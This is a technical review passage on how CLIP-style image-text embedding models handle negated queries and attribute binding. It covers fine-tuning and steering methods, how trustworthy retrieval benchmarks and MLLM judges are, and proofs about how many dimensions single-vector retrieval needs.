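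That figure doesn't show that the encoder represents which object a caption excludes. Negated captions contain words like "no" or "without", so a classifier could find them even if the encoder recorded only which words were present. Other analyses found negated and affirmative captions close together. In a two-dimensional map from *Not Just What's There* (2026), "there is a woman" and "there is not a woman" lie side by side, far from sentences about other things. Such a map mostly reflects the largest differences, so it can hide a small but consistent one.

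Alshehri and colleagues provide better evidence that the encoder records *what* is excluded. They split the embedding of "no X" as they had split those of "and" queries. When they multiplied the remainder by increasing factors, the share of comparisons in which the photo without X scored higher rose from 12% to about 66%. The effect disappeared when they swapped remainders between objects, so each remainder carries information about its own object. For "neither A nor B", the remainder pointed the wrong way, and amplifying it didn't help.

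Sammani and colleagues used their classifier to change CLIP's behaviour. The classifier's weights define a direction w of length one that points from plain captions towards negated ones. At every layer, they replace the internal state h with

(1 − a) h + a |h| w

where a sets the strength and |h| is the length of h, which keeps the state at roughly its usual size. The best value of a was 0.13, and larger values distorted the rest of the meaning. This method, called steering, leaves the model's weights and the stored image vectors unchanged.

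A test of steering used 900 short queries, such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier", on 25,000 COCO photographs, with an MLLM judging the results. The first result was right for 54.3% of queries with steering, 44.9% with plain CLIP and 53.1% with a CLIP model fine-tuned on millions of negated captions. With two smaller judges, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher. Steering therefore did about as well as fine-tuning, using only 4,000 captions and no images. Its first result was still wrong for nearly half the queries, perhaps because steering pushes every query in the same direction whatever the excluded object is.

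Another test used 200 unusual generated pictures for ten queries such as "a book not made of paper". Steering got the first result right for eight of the ten, CLIP for six, and the fine-tuned model and NegCLIP for five. With only ten queries, these differences are small.

### Fine-tuning on negated captions

Adding negated captions to the training data to make up for their shortage can go wrong. ConCLIP was trained on 228,000 examples that included negated captions as wrong answers. Alhamoud and colleagues found that its embeddings of negated captions collapsed towards a single point, whichever object was negated. Sammani and colleagues saw the consequence in search, where ConCLIP returned pictures of a toilet for "a kitchen with no fridge" and found no correct image for any of the ten unusual queries.

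A shortcut would explain this. Park and colleagues note that CC-Neg, the benchmark released with ConCLIP, treats every caption that contains a negation as false. If training does the same, a model can lower its loss by giving all negated captions low scores with all images, without learning what the negation applies to. This shortcut resembles the general adjustment that Kim and colleagues predicted.

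Park and colleagues avoided the shortcut by training NegationCLIP on negated captions that are true. A language model proposed an object that would fit the scene, an MLLM confirmed that the image didn't contain it, and the language model edited the caption to say it was absent. They made more captions from questions about images that had the answer "no", which cover actions and attributes as well as objects. They trained only the text encoder on the resulting 229,000 pairs, so a search engine could keep its existing image vectors.

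NegationCLIP's accuracy on the giraffe-type pairs rose from 71.0% to 80.2%. On a test with a negated description and two regions of a photo showing the same kind of object, it rose from 57.7% to 64.1% (guessing gives 50%). When the captions negated random objects instead of plausible ones, accuracy on the giraffe-type pairs rose only to 73.8%.

Alhamoud and colleagues used a larger dataset of about 10 million images from the web collection CC12M and 30 million negated captions. They also made a version with another 40 million captions for training on four-way questions. The table shows CLIP's results on COCO as percentages.

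| Training data | Recall@5, original captions | Recall@5, negated captions | Four-way questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| Original CC12M captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| Negated captions | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| Negated captions and questions | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |

Training on negated captions raised recall on negated queries by 9.8 points, but training on ordinary captions alone raised it by 6.5. The distinct effect of the negated captions was to narrow the gap between negated and ordinary queries from 6.8 points to 0.7. A model that had learned to ignore the negated clause in a long caption would behave the same way. Adding the questions to the training improved question scores but lowered recall.

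A model's search results also do not always match its question scores. The next table gives the same models' results on four tests, in per cent. Alshehri and colleagues ran the first three. In the second, the model picks between captions like "bicycle" and "no bicycle" for one photo, and in the third it ranks photos for "no X". The last column gives the average precision Kim and colleagues report for the simpler COCO-Confusion queries.

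| Model | Four-way questions | Choosing "X" or "no X" | Ranking photos for "no X" | COCO-Confusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50–80 |
| CLIP | 39.3 | 58.0 | 11.2 | 63.2 |
| NegCLIP | 28.7 | 66.0 | 9.3 | 64.4 |
| ConCLIP | 25.7 | 67.7 | 17.2 | – |
| NegationCLIP | 31.0 | 76.3 | 19.0 | 72.9 |
| CLIP with CC12M negations | 54.5 | 73.7 | 12.7 | 68.8 |
| NegCLIP with CC12M negations | 56.2 | 77.3 | 10.9 | – |

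The last column doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because Kim and colleagues' plain CLIP uses the LAION-2B weights, while the CC12M model started from OpenAI's.

All five fine-tuned models got better at choosing between the captions "X" and "no X" for a photo, but in searches for "no X", all of them still ranked photos with X first most of the time. For example, suppose a photo with a dog scores 0.28 for "a dog" and a photo without one scores 0.18. Fine-tuning could halve the weight of "dog" in "no dog" and add a constant 0.115, so that the two photos score 0.255 and 0.205 for "no dog". The model now picks the right caption for each photo, because 0.28 is higher than 0.255 and 0.205 is higher than 0.18. But a search for "no dog" still ranks the photo with the dog first, because 0.255 is higher than 0.205.

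NegCLIP's strong results on NegBench searches also have less to do with negation than they seem to. Sammani and colleagues had an MLLM judge whether each model's first result fitted the scene in the query and whether the excluded object was absent. Both were true for 53.1% of NegCLIP's results, against 40.3% for CLIP and 43.8% for the model trained on CC12M negations. But when the scene fitted, the excluded object was absent in 85% to 88% of cases for every model, including ConCLIP, so NegCLIP's advantage came from finding the right scene more often.

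Newer training methods use less data. Cai and colleagues generate the negated captions during training, by taking a noun from the caption of a similar image in the batch and stating that it is absent. This lengthens training by only 2.5%, and each image gets different captions every time. Their model, TNG-CLIP, scored 52.5% on the COCO questions, compared with 46.9% for the CC12M model under the same scoring. Its recall@5 on negated queries was 61.1%, compared with 51.9% for the CC12M model. Its recall@5 on the original captions was 62.0%, so the gap between the two kinds of query again almost closed. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) concentrates on the front layers of the text encoder, where Quantmeyer and colleagues found that the word "no" first takes effect.

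Le, Durrant and colleagues (2026) trained *HANCLIP* on only 20,000 examples with a loss that measures distances in a curved space. They report average gains of more than 17% in retrieval with negated queries and nearly 4.4% on the questions. Many of their training sentences are double negatives or put a phrase such as "There is no doubt that" before the original caption. These sentences exclude nothing from the picture, so they teach a model that a negation word doesn't always make a caption false. That is useful against a collapse like ConCLIP's, but it is not the same as learning to penalise an image that shows a dog when the query excludes dogs.

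Pokhrel and colleagues found that CLIP was right 6.8% of the time on COCO questions where the right answer only denied an object. The best fine-tuned model in their comparison, CLIP with CC12M negations, reached 33.2%, eight points above guessing. Their own method, which leaves CLIP unchanged and scores the denied object separately, reached 68.1% without comparing the answer options with one another.

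## How far the benchmarks can be trusted

A benchmark measures relevance only if its gallery contains images that share a query's topic but don't match the query, and its labels mark every correct image. If the gallery lacks such images, a model that matches only topics can get a high score. Incomplete labels cause a model to lose points for returning correct images. Most of the tests described so far fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

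| Test | Confusing images in the gallery | Correct images with a label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COCO captions | few | one per caption |
| NegBench searches on COCO | few, unless the generated pairs are added | one per query |
| COCO-Confusion | 20% to 50% of the gallery | all, going by COCO's object annotations |
| EDIR | three per query, among 178,645 images | one per query |
| Winoground, and COLA's two-object test | one, in a gallery of two | all |
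| ARO and SugarCrepe | none, because the model chooses a caption | – |

The more closely a wrong image resembles what the query describes, the more likely a person would accept it as a match. Galleries full of confusing images, such as EDIR's, therefore need the most careful labels.

The best models also all do well on easy galleries, which makes them hard to tell apart. *Can Frontier LLMs Match Natively Multimodal Embeddings?* (2026) notes that top scores for full-gallery search on Flickr30k are largely saturated, and uses small sets of hard negatives instead.

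### Correct images without a label

Each COCO caption describes one photo, and the benchmark counts only that photo as correct. But a caption about a man swinging a tennis racket fits many COCO photos. In *ECCV Caption*, Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022) looked for the missing matches. The test set has 125 million possible pairs, too many to check, so they sampled 1,333 captions and 1,261 photos and had five models propose the top five matches for each. Crowd workers judged about 43,000 of the proposed pairs and accepted about half. Including matches from an earlier relabelling project, each caption had 8.5 correct photos on average. COCO's own labels covered only 13.8% of the matches people had confirmed for the captions.

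With several correct photos per query, a measure can look beyond the first hit. Chun and colleagues used mAP@R, which for a query with R correct images looks at the first R results:

AP@R = [ P(1) rel(1) + … + P(R) rel(R) ] / R

For each query, mAP@R averages P(i) × rel(i) over the first R results, where R is the number of correct images, P(i) is the share of correct images among the first i results, and rel(i) is 1 if result i is correct and 0 if not. These scores are then averaged over all queries. Suppose eight photos are correct. A list in which only the first result is right scores 12.5%, and a list in which only the first result is wrong scores 66%. Recall@1 gives the same two lists 100% and 0%. When people compared such lists, they strongly preferred the one with seven correct photos.

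The new labels and measure changed the ranking of 25 models. The rank correlation with COCO's recall@1, measured on galleries of 1,000 photos, was 0.72 for recall@1 on the new labels and 0.47 for mAP@R, so both the labels and counting results beyond the first affected the ranking. CLIP ViT-L/14 beat PCME, a model trained only on COCO, on COCO's recall@1 (46.4% to 38.0%) but lost to it on mAP@R (28.0% to 37.1%). These scores average the two search directions.

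The new labels favour the five models that proposed candidate photos, and others like them, because a correct photo that none of the five proposed stays unlabelled. PCME was one of the five, but that can't explain its whole lead, because a smaller CLIP was also one of them and scored only 26.8%. The relabelled sets are also small. When Vo and colleagues re-scored their results with ECCV Caption's labels, only 643 captions applied to their gallery, too few to confirm differences of up to 1.7 points between two versions of their method.

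Missing labels still distort results for newer models. Beňová, Gregor and Šimko (2026), in *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*, built a search test from SVO-Probes, an older benchmark that pairs each caption with a right image and a wrong one that differs in the subject, verb or object. They ran six models, including CLIP, SigLIP 2 and Qwen3-VL-Embedding, over all 13,285 images and had a person judge the top ten results for 100 captions. The first result was right for 10% to 13% of captions according to the benchmark's labels, but for 64% to 80% according to human judgement. Missing labels explain most of the low scores, though every model's first result was still wrong for at least a fifth of the captions.

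### Negated queries and the two-question judge

Sammani and colleagues argue that benchmarks with negated captions contain many unlabelled correct images, because a program writes each negated caption for one photo without checking the others. Mentioning a missing object also does little to narrow the search. If 20 photos show a clean kitchen and two of them contain people, "a clean kitchen with no person in sight" matches 18 photos, while "a clean kitchen with a red kettle" might match only one.

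An MLLM judge replaced the labels. A language model turns each query into two questions. For a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier, one question would be whether the image shows a supermarket with a shopping cart, and the other whether it shows a cashier. The judge, a version of Qwen3-VL, answers the question about the scene first. If the answer is yes, it answers the question about the excluded object, and the image passes if that answer is no. Without the scene question, a model like ConCLIP could pass by retrieving a picture of a toilet, which does satisfy "no fridge".

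The table gives the results for the first image returned on NegBench's COCO queries, in per cent, with the 32-billion-parameter judge.

| Model | Recall@1 by the benchmark's labels | Scene fits | Scene fits and excluded object is absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 24 | 47.2 | 40.3 |
| ConCLIP | 26 | 47.2 | 41.6 |
| CLIP with CC12M negations | 28 | 49.9 | 43.8 |
| NegCLIP | 37 | 62.0 | 53.1 |

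Every model scores about 16 points higher with the judge than on recall@1, and their order doesn't change. The gaps between models barely change either. NegCLIP, for example, leads CLIP by 13 points on both measures. The judge adds separate results for the two questions, which recall@1 can't provide.

The models' ranking changes with the queries. On SimpleNeg, the set of 900 short queries that Sammani and colleagues used to test steering, the same judge accepted only 46.0% of NegCLIP's first results. That was barely more than for plain CLIP and less than for the CLIP model with CC12M negations, while ConCLIP fell to 30.7%. Which of these models handles negation better therefore depends on the kind of query.

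It is less clear that the labels miss more correct images for negated queries than for ordinary ones. On NegBench, about 40 of CLIP's first results per hundred queries were good, and the labels marked 24 of those (60%) as correct. On only 100 ordinary COCO captions, Beňová and colleagues found that the labels marked 42 of 63 good first results (67%) as correct, using a larger CLIP model and a different judge. With so few captions, the difference could easily be chance.

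Absence is harder to label than presence. A chest X-ray report may confirm a finding, rule it out, call it uncertain, or not mention it. The main test in *CXR-Retrieve* (2026) accepts an image for "no B" unless the report confirms B, while a stricter version requires the report to rule B out. The main test may overestimate how well a model handles negation, but the stricter version leaves fewer correct images.

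Negated queries also tend to be longer, which could lower scores by itself. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of negation and length for image generators by varying how many statements must be true and how many must be false, each from zero to two. Nine of eleven generators did worse with one negated statement than with one positive statement.

### What can go wrong with an MLLM judge

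Beňová and colleagues paid about six dollars to have OpenAI's o3 label 6,554 image-caption pairs. They compared its labels with people's, whereas Sammani and colleagues infer that their judge is reliable from its performance on harder visual tasks. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64 to 0.68 between pairs of the three human annotators and 0.57 to 0.61 between o3 and each annotator. On a small COCO sample, o3 was stricter than the human expert and rejected about a third of the pairs that the expert accepted. GPT-4o agreed with people markedly less often than o3 did.

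Some models tend toward yes or toward no when asked whether an image matches a caption. Beňová and colleagues tested several on caption queries from SVO-Probes. BLIP-2's component for matching images to captions rejected 77% of the correct images, while a yes-or-no version of Qwen3-VL-Embedding accepted 41% of the wrong ones. Qwen2.5-VL, asked directly, gave the most balanced answers, accepting 76% of the correct images and rejecting 83% of the wrong ones.

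Even a balanced judge shrinks the differences between models. If a share p of a model's first results is truly correct, a judge with Qwen2.5-VL's error rates would pass

0.76 p + 0.17 (1 − p) = 0.17 + 0.59 p

A model that is right 40% of the time would score 41%, and one that is right 60% of the time would score 52%, so a 20-point lead would look like about 12. The ranking of the models is reliable only if the judge makes errors equally often on every model's results. The question about the excluded object is a particular risk, because a judge that overlooks a small cashier at the back of the shop will record the cashier as absent, which wrongly raises the model's score.

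### Foils that give themselves away

Tests in which a model chooses between captions have a different weakness, because awkward wording can reveal which caption is wrong. Hsieh and colleagues compared CLIP with two text-only models, a grammar checker and Vera, which rates how plausible a statement is. On nine of ten benchmark tasks that predate their SugarCrepe benchmark, one of the two text-only models beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

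After ChatGPT had written SugarCrepe's foils, people removed those that happened to fit the image. Hsieh and colleagues then computed, for each example,

gap = score of the right caption − score of the foil

with both text-only models. The two gaps place each example as a point on a grid. For every cell of the grid, they took the cell on the opposite side of the centre, where the gaps have the opposite signs, and dropped examples at random from the fuller of the two. Each text-only model then preferred the foil about as often as the right caption, and its accuracy fell to about 50%.

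SugarCrepe leaves out foils made by adding "no" or "not", because the added word identifies the foil. Hsieh and colleagues found that a CLIP model fine-tuned with such foils scored 99.5% on other foils of that kind, while a model given ordinary fine-tuning scored 61.2%. The two models scored about the same on SugarCrepe. NegCLIP-style training gained more than 10 points in 11 of 16 comparisons on foils made in the older ways, but in none of the comparisons on SugarCrepe.

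SugarCrepe's balancing worked only against the models used for it. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) audited 17 benchmarks in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*. On SugarCrepe, the grammar checker used in the filtering scored 52.7%, but a related model scored 68.5% and an unrelated language model 79.5%.

Length was one clue. A language model's log-likelihood for a caption is the sum of the log probabilities of its words:

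log P(caption) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 | word 1) + …

A caption's log-likelihood is a sum over its word pieces, and no term is above zero, so a longer caption usually scores lower. Foils that add a detail are longer than the right caption, and choosing the caption with the higher log-likelihood was right for 92% to 94% of them. When Udandarao and colleagues divided the sum by the number of word pieces, accuracy on these foils fell to 52% for added attributes and 16% for added objects.

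The strongest text-only model tested was an image captioner fine-tuned on COCO and run without the image. It averaged 82.4% on SugarCrepe, against 72.9% for CLIP. On foils that swap two parts of the caption, it scored 74% for objects and 78% for attributes, about the same as NegCLIP's 75%. NegCLIP may still use the image, but its score on these foils isn't evidence that it does. CLIP clearly led only on foils that replaced an object (91% against 72%), because the image is most useful there.

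A model that ignores the images always fails Winoground, because it prefers the same caption for both images. Udandarao and colleagues recommend two-way tests like this, with right and wrong captions from the same kind of source. The right and wrong images should also come from the same kind of source, because a model can sometimes spot the wrong image just from signs that an image generator made it.

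### Choosing a caption, choosing an image and searching

Of the 17 benchmarks in that audit, ten test only whether a model can choose the right caption for an image: ARO, CREPE, SugarCrepe, SugarCrepe++, VL-CheckList, VALSE, ColorFoil, BLA, What'sUp and CC-Neg. SVO-Probes and COLA test whether it can choose the right image for a caption. Winoground, ColorSwap, COCO-Counterfactuals, EqBen-Video and CounterCurate test both. The last seven are more useful for judging image search, because a model can improve at choosing captions without ranking images any better, as CS-CLIP and the negation models did.

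Choosing between two images is still much easier than searching a collection. Beňová and colleagues took 100 SVO-Probes captions and measured how often the right image outscored a wrong one from each of three sources.

| Source of the wrong image | Right image scores higher |
| --- | --- |
| Random image from the gallery | 96–99% |
| The benchmark's own wrong image | 87–95% |
| A wrong image from another model's top ten | 77–85% |

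Ranking the right image above ten wrong images from other models' results was as hard as ranking it above 200 to 430 random ones. The benchmark's own wrong images were easier than the retrieved ones because they change one part of the caption's meaning, whereas a search returns the images closest to the query in the embedding space. On SugarCrepe, however, the wrong captions written for the benchmark were harder than those from real searches.

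Passing the two-image test also did little to predict whether a search for the same query would return a correct result first. Across the models and both search directions, the first result was correct for 52% to 91% of the queries that passed and 53% to 86% of those that failed. No model failed the test on more than 35 queries, so this comparison could have missed a moderate link.

### Composed queries and explicit wrong images

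Some newer tests label wrong images as well as right ones. *PinPoint* (Mahadev, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers composed image search, the same task as EDIR, with instructions such as "change the shirt to blue". It has 7,635 queries and a gallery of 109,601 images. On average, a query has 9.1 images marked correct and 32.8 marked wrong. Three MLLMs proposed descriptions of right and wrong answers, and Mahadev and colleagues collected matching images from the web. They kept an image only if all three models gave it the same clear label and a person confirmed that label.

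Recall@10 is unaffected by wrong images once the top ten includes a correct one, so the table gives mean average precision over the first ten results (mAP@10), with and without the labelled wrong images in the gallery, and how often those images appear in the top ten. All three measures are in per cent.

| Method | mAP@10 without the wrong images | mAP@10 with them | Wrong images in the top ten |
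| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta CLIP 2, instruction only | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Meta CLIP 2, picture and instruction | 6.2 | 4.4 | 7.2 |
| MMRet-CLIP-L, trained for composed search | 19.7 | 17.8 | 12.0 |
| MMRet-MLLM-S1, an MLLM-based embedder | 23.8 | 22.4 | 9.1 |
| Target description by GPT-5, then Meta CLIP 2 | 28.5 | 26.6 | 9.0 |

A low figure in the last column is good only if the model also finds the right images, so the columns have to be read together. Using only the instruction, Meta CLIP 2 returned few of the labelled wrong images, but it also found hardly any right ones. A model that doesn't get near the right images won't reach the confusing ones either.

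Each PinPoint query comes in six phrasings. For MMRet-CLIP-L, the gap between the best and worst phrasing averaged 18.8 points, more than its mAP@10 of 17.8. A benchmark with one phrasing per query cannot measure this variation. Mahadev and colleagues acknowledge that some correct images may be missing from PinPoint's labels.

Many queries in older composed-image benchmarks don't need both the picture and the text. Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues (2026), in *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?*, ran eleven embedders on four benchmarks with the full query, the text alone and the picture alone. They counted a query as a shortcut if at least one model ranked the target in its top ten using only the text or only the picture. Shortcuts made up 83.6% of queries in CIRR, 74.5% in CIRCO, 38.7% in LaSCo and 32.2% in FashionIQ.

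People checked 4,741 of the remaining queries and found only 1,689 sound. Most of the others were too broad, with at least ten images that fitted, so the benchmark would mark good answers wrong. *Instance-Level Composed Image Retrieval* (2025) gives an example from CIRCO, where an image that fits "shows only one person" counts as an error.

On CIRR, the recall@10 of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-Embedding fell from 70.1% on all queries to 17.2% on those that no model could solve by the shortcut of using only one input, and to 24.1% on the sound queries. Some of the fall comes from removing easy queries along with the shortcuts, so it doesn't measure how much of the original score came from shortcuts.

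### Labels and clusters in photo archives

Real collections add another difficulty, since the search term may be a cataloguer's word. In *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures*, Sebastian, Hoppe and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP on three archives of historical photographs: a German colonial collection, the work of the Catalan press photographer Josep Maria Sagarra, and FAIR Photos, a collection of European press photographs. They used terms from the Art and Architecture Thesaurus, such as "fishing tackle", as queries and counted an image as correct if it was filed under the term.

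For each term, they measured visual coherence and alignment. Visual coherence is the average cosine between the embeddings of pairs of the term's photographs, so it is high when the photographs form a tight cluster. Alignment is the cosine between the term's embedding and the centre of the photograph embeddings. The two were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). The table gives search quality as NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when correct images rank near the top. "High" and "low" mean above or below the collection's median.

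| Coherence | Alignment | German colonial | Sagarra | FAIR Photos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | 0.144 | 0.233 | 0.444 |
| Low | High | 0.126 | 0.071 | 0.315 |
| High | Low | 0.027 | 0.034 | 0.162 |
| Low | Low | 0.051 | 0.044 | 0.114 |

In two of the three collections, a tight cluster with a badly placed label did worse than a scattered one. The geometry helps to explain this. For a large group of photographs with embeddings of length one, the label's average score is

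average score ≈ alignment × √coherence

Raising coherence from 0.70 to 0.75 increases the average score by only 3.5%, but it also makes the photographs' scores more alike. If the label is far from a coherent group, all of its photographs miss the top ten, whereas a few photographs from a scattered group may be near the label by chance.

Fine-tuning CLIP on the archives raised the average NDCG@10 from 0.114 to about 0.25. It mainly moved labels closer to their clusters and did little to tighten the clusters, so it suits terms like "featherwork" better than "exhibitions", whose photographs have little in common visually. Gaps in the catalogues also affect the scores. Automatic keyword matching supplied the German terms and covered 56% of the images, and a harbour photo that nobody tagged "boats" would count as a wrong answer for that term. For scattered categories, Sebastian and colleagues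 suggest letting people browse by category or search with an example photo, but they have not tested this.

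## What a single vector can express

CLIP's failures with colours, exclusions and missing objects might come from its training or from summarising each image as one vector. To tell these causes apart, it helps to ask whether vectors of a given size exist that would rank the images correctly, whether training finds them, and whether the trained encoder also produces good vectors for queries it has never seen.

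If a query has a single correct image and no two images have the same embedding, some query vector always ranks the correct image first. That image's own embedding is one such vector, since its cosine is 1 with that image and less with every other. A suitable vector can fail to exist only when a query has several correct images, or when some rule ties the embeddings of different texts and images together.

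### The argument of *Is CLIP ideal?*

*Is CLIP ideal?* concludes that good vectors don't exist. It sets out four conditions for a space of vectors of length one, and argues that no space can meet the first together with any of the others:

- Content: an image of a car and a ball scores higher with "car" than with "horse", and two images of the same object in different colours are more alike than images of different objects.
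- Binding: a red car scores higher with "red" than a black car does, and a red car with a black ball has a different embedding from a black car with a red ball.
- Space: moving the objects changes the embedding, and images that share a location or a spatial relation are more alike than images that don't.
- Negation: "chair" is less similar to "not a chair" than any other text is, an image of a chair scores lower with "not a chair" than with other texts, and "not a chair" and "not a penguin" are more alike than "chair" and "penguin".

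The proof begins with images that contain two objects. The content condition only requires the objects present to score higher than the absent ones. The proof replaces this condition with a quantity to maximise, the image's similarity to its two objects minus its similarity to all the others. If the embeddings of all the objects add up to zero, the only vector that maximises this quantity is the sum of the two objects' embeddings, rescaled to length one.

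The proof then writes the embedding of a red car as the embedding of a car, slightly shrunk, plus a multiple p of the embedding of "red". If p is the same for cars and balls, a red car with a black ball has the embedding

(1 − δ) i(car) + p t(red) + (1 − δ) i(ball) + q t(black)

up to rescaling, where i and t are the image and text embeddings, δ is small and q is the multiple for "black". The swapped scene adds up the same four terms, so the two embeddings are identical and the binding condition fails.

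Both steps assume more than the conditions require. Many vectors satisfy the content condition, and the proof keeps only one of them. Assuming that "red" shifts every object in the same direction by the same amount also rules out binding from the start. A counterexample needs only five dimensions:

| Image | Square | Triangle | Orange | Blue | Pairing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orange square, blue triangle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.32 |
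| Blue square, orange triangle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.32 |

The two images each score 0.6 with "square" and "triangle" and 0 with an object assigned its own separate dimension, so the content condition holds. The cosine between the images is 0.80, so their embeddings differ, as binding requires. If each caption has the same vector as its image, the caption scores 1.00 with the right image and 0.80 with the wrong one.

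The paper's supplement tests the binding proof by adding random noise to the vectors, and finds that the cosine between the two scenes stays close to 1. But the condition only requires a cosine below 1, and a search succeeds if the right image scores even slightly higher. A trained encoder could also add something more useful than random noise. Simple classifiers could tell from real CLIP vectors which object had which colour, so those vectors do differ between pairings.

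### Which conditions a search needs

The proof about space has the same weakness. It uses three images of the same two objects, A, B and C, and three captions. Image A fits all three captions, B fits captions 1 and 2, and C fits only caption 3. Maximising similarity to right captions minus similarity to wrong ones gives the images these components, apart from what they share:

A: t₁ + t₂ + t₃

B: t₁ + t₂ − t₃

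C: −t₁ − t₂ + t₃

The minus signs make B and C exact opposites, so A can't meet the condition of being similar to both. But the conditions don't require an image to be as far from a wrong caption as it is close to a right one. If wrong captions have zero weight, B becomes t₁ + t₂ and C becomes t₃. If the captions are also at right angles to each other, A has a positive dot product with both B and C, which removes the contradiction.

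For negation, suppose five objects have evenly spread embeddings, so that every pair has a cosine of −0.25. The best vector for "not a chair" is then provably the exact opposite of the vector for "chair". "Not a chair" and "not a penguin" therefore also have a cosine of −0.25, the same as "chair" and "penguin", which violates the last part of the negation condition.

A search compares a text with images, though, not with another text. For "not a chair", pictures without a chair should outscore pictures with one, and they do with the vector in the proof, which scores −1 with a chair and 0.25 with each of the other four objects. A text also doesn't have to be the least similar text to its negation. People usually ask for something like "a kitchen without a fridge", and its vector should stay fairly close to that of "a kitchen with a fridge", because both searches should return kitchens.

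Even the condition on pairs of texts can hold. Five evenly spread vectors, with a cosine of −0.25 between each pair, span only four dimensions, so a fifth dimension can mark negation. If "not a chair" is −0.8 times the chair vector plus 0.6 in the new dimension, its cosine with "not a penguin" is 0.64 × (−0.25) + 0.36 = 0.20. The picture of a chair scores −0.8 against "not a chair" and the other pictures score 0.2, so the search still ranks the chair last.

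The paper shows that an encoder can't bind attributes if it represents a scene as a plain sum of objects and attributes, and CLIP's vectors come fairly close to such sums. But the small dual encoders that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch learned to bind attributes with one vector per input.

*Is CLIP ideal?* also reports that a fine-tuned CLIP model scored 25.5% on What'sUp, the benchmark of spatial relations, and that a small network scoring pairs of frozen embeddings reached 25.4%. CLIP itself scored 30.5%, and guessing would give 25%. The training used a small set of synthetic images, so these results are weak evidence about whether good vectors exist. The linear map from the binding experiments did much better on the same benchmark.

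### A relevance matrix for four photos

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, ask how many dimensions a given set of searches needs. Their relevance matrix has one row per query and one column per item, and records which items are relevant to which queries. If the vectors have d dimensions, the matrix of scores has rank at most d, meaning that d rows are enough to build all the others by weighted sums. The sign rank of the relevance matrix is the lowest rank of any score matrix that is positive for relevant items and negative for the rest. The number of dimensions the searches need is either the sign rank or one less.

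This example has four photos, and each of the six possible pairs is the answer to some query. The image vectors are shown before rescaling.

| Query | Query vector | Cat on a sofa (1, 1, 1) | Dog on a sofa (−1, 1, −1) | Cat on a lawn (1, −1, −1) | Dog on a lawn (−1, −1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a cat | (1, 0, 0) | + | − | + | − |
| a dog | (−1, 0, 0) | − | + | − | + |
| a sofa | (0, 1, 0) | + | + | − | − |
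| a lawn | (0, −1, 0) | − | − | + | + |
| a cat on a sofa or a dog on a lawn | (0, 0, 1) | + | − | − | + |
| a dog on a sofa or a cat on a lawn | (0, 0, −1) | − | + | + | − |

Three dimensions are enough, because every relevant photo scores 0.58 and every other photo −0.58. Two dimensions are too few, because image vectors of length one then lie on a circle, where the two images nearest to a query are always neighbours. Four images have only four pairs of neighbours, so two of the six possible pairs can never be the top two results. If the photos sit at the corners of a square, the first four queries work, but no query vector returns the cat on the sofa and the dog on the lawn as the top two results, because they are at opposite corners.

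### How many dimensions are enough

Weller and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. Suppose that for every set of k items out of n, some query ranks exactly those k first, and that the lowest score in the set beats the highest score outside it by at least 2γ. Then

number of sets of k items ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

Two queries with different answers have to be at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit on a sphere in d dimensions.

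With a million items and a score gap of 0.2, being able to return every possible set of a given size requires at least 12 dimensions for sets of two, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Common CLIP and SigLIP models have 768 or 1,152. With a gap of 0.03, which is closer to the differences between real CLIP scores, the requirement for sets of 1,000 falls to about 1,875. But no search engine has to return every possible set of 1,000 images. QUEST, a text search benchmark, has 3,357 queries with about 20 answers each, while its documents could form roughly 10⁹² sets of 20.

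If the score gap can be as small as one likes, far fewer dimensions are enough. Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, point out that if each query has at most k relevant items, 2k + 1 dimensions always suffice, however many items there are. Number the items 1 to n and give item j the vector (1, j, j², …, j²ᵏ). A query's vector then holds the coefficients of a polynomial, and the score is the polynomial's value at j. It only has to be positive at the relevant items and negative at the others. For four items of which the first and last are relevant, the polynomial

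(1.5 − j)(3.5 − j) = 5.25 − 5j + j²

gives the scores 1.25, −0.75, −0.75 and 1.25.

These vectors would be useless in practice, because the powers of j become enormous and rescaling shrinks the score gaps to almost nothing. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, calculate the margin this construction guarantees. For 50,000 items with two relevant items per query, that margin is about 7 × 10⁻²¹, far smaller than the rounding errors of an ordinary search index.

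They also show that a wide margin doesn't take many dimensions. When each query has at most k relevant items in a collection of n, a dimension proportional to k log n is enough for a margin of about 1/(2√k), which is close to the best possible if every set of k items has to be retrievable. The required dimension grows only with the logarithm of n, which helps explain how systems can search billions of items using vectors of about 1,000 numbers.

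### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues built a text benchmark called LIMIT to show the limit in practice. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that a person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing. Every query has two correct answers. All the answers come from one set of 46 documents, and the queries cover nearly all 1,035 possible pairs from that set.

The embedding models struggled to reach a recall@100 of 20%, while BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, was almost perfect. On a version with only 46 documents, the best embedding model had a recall@2 below 60%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that was given all 46 documents and all the queries at once, answered every query correctly.

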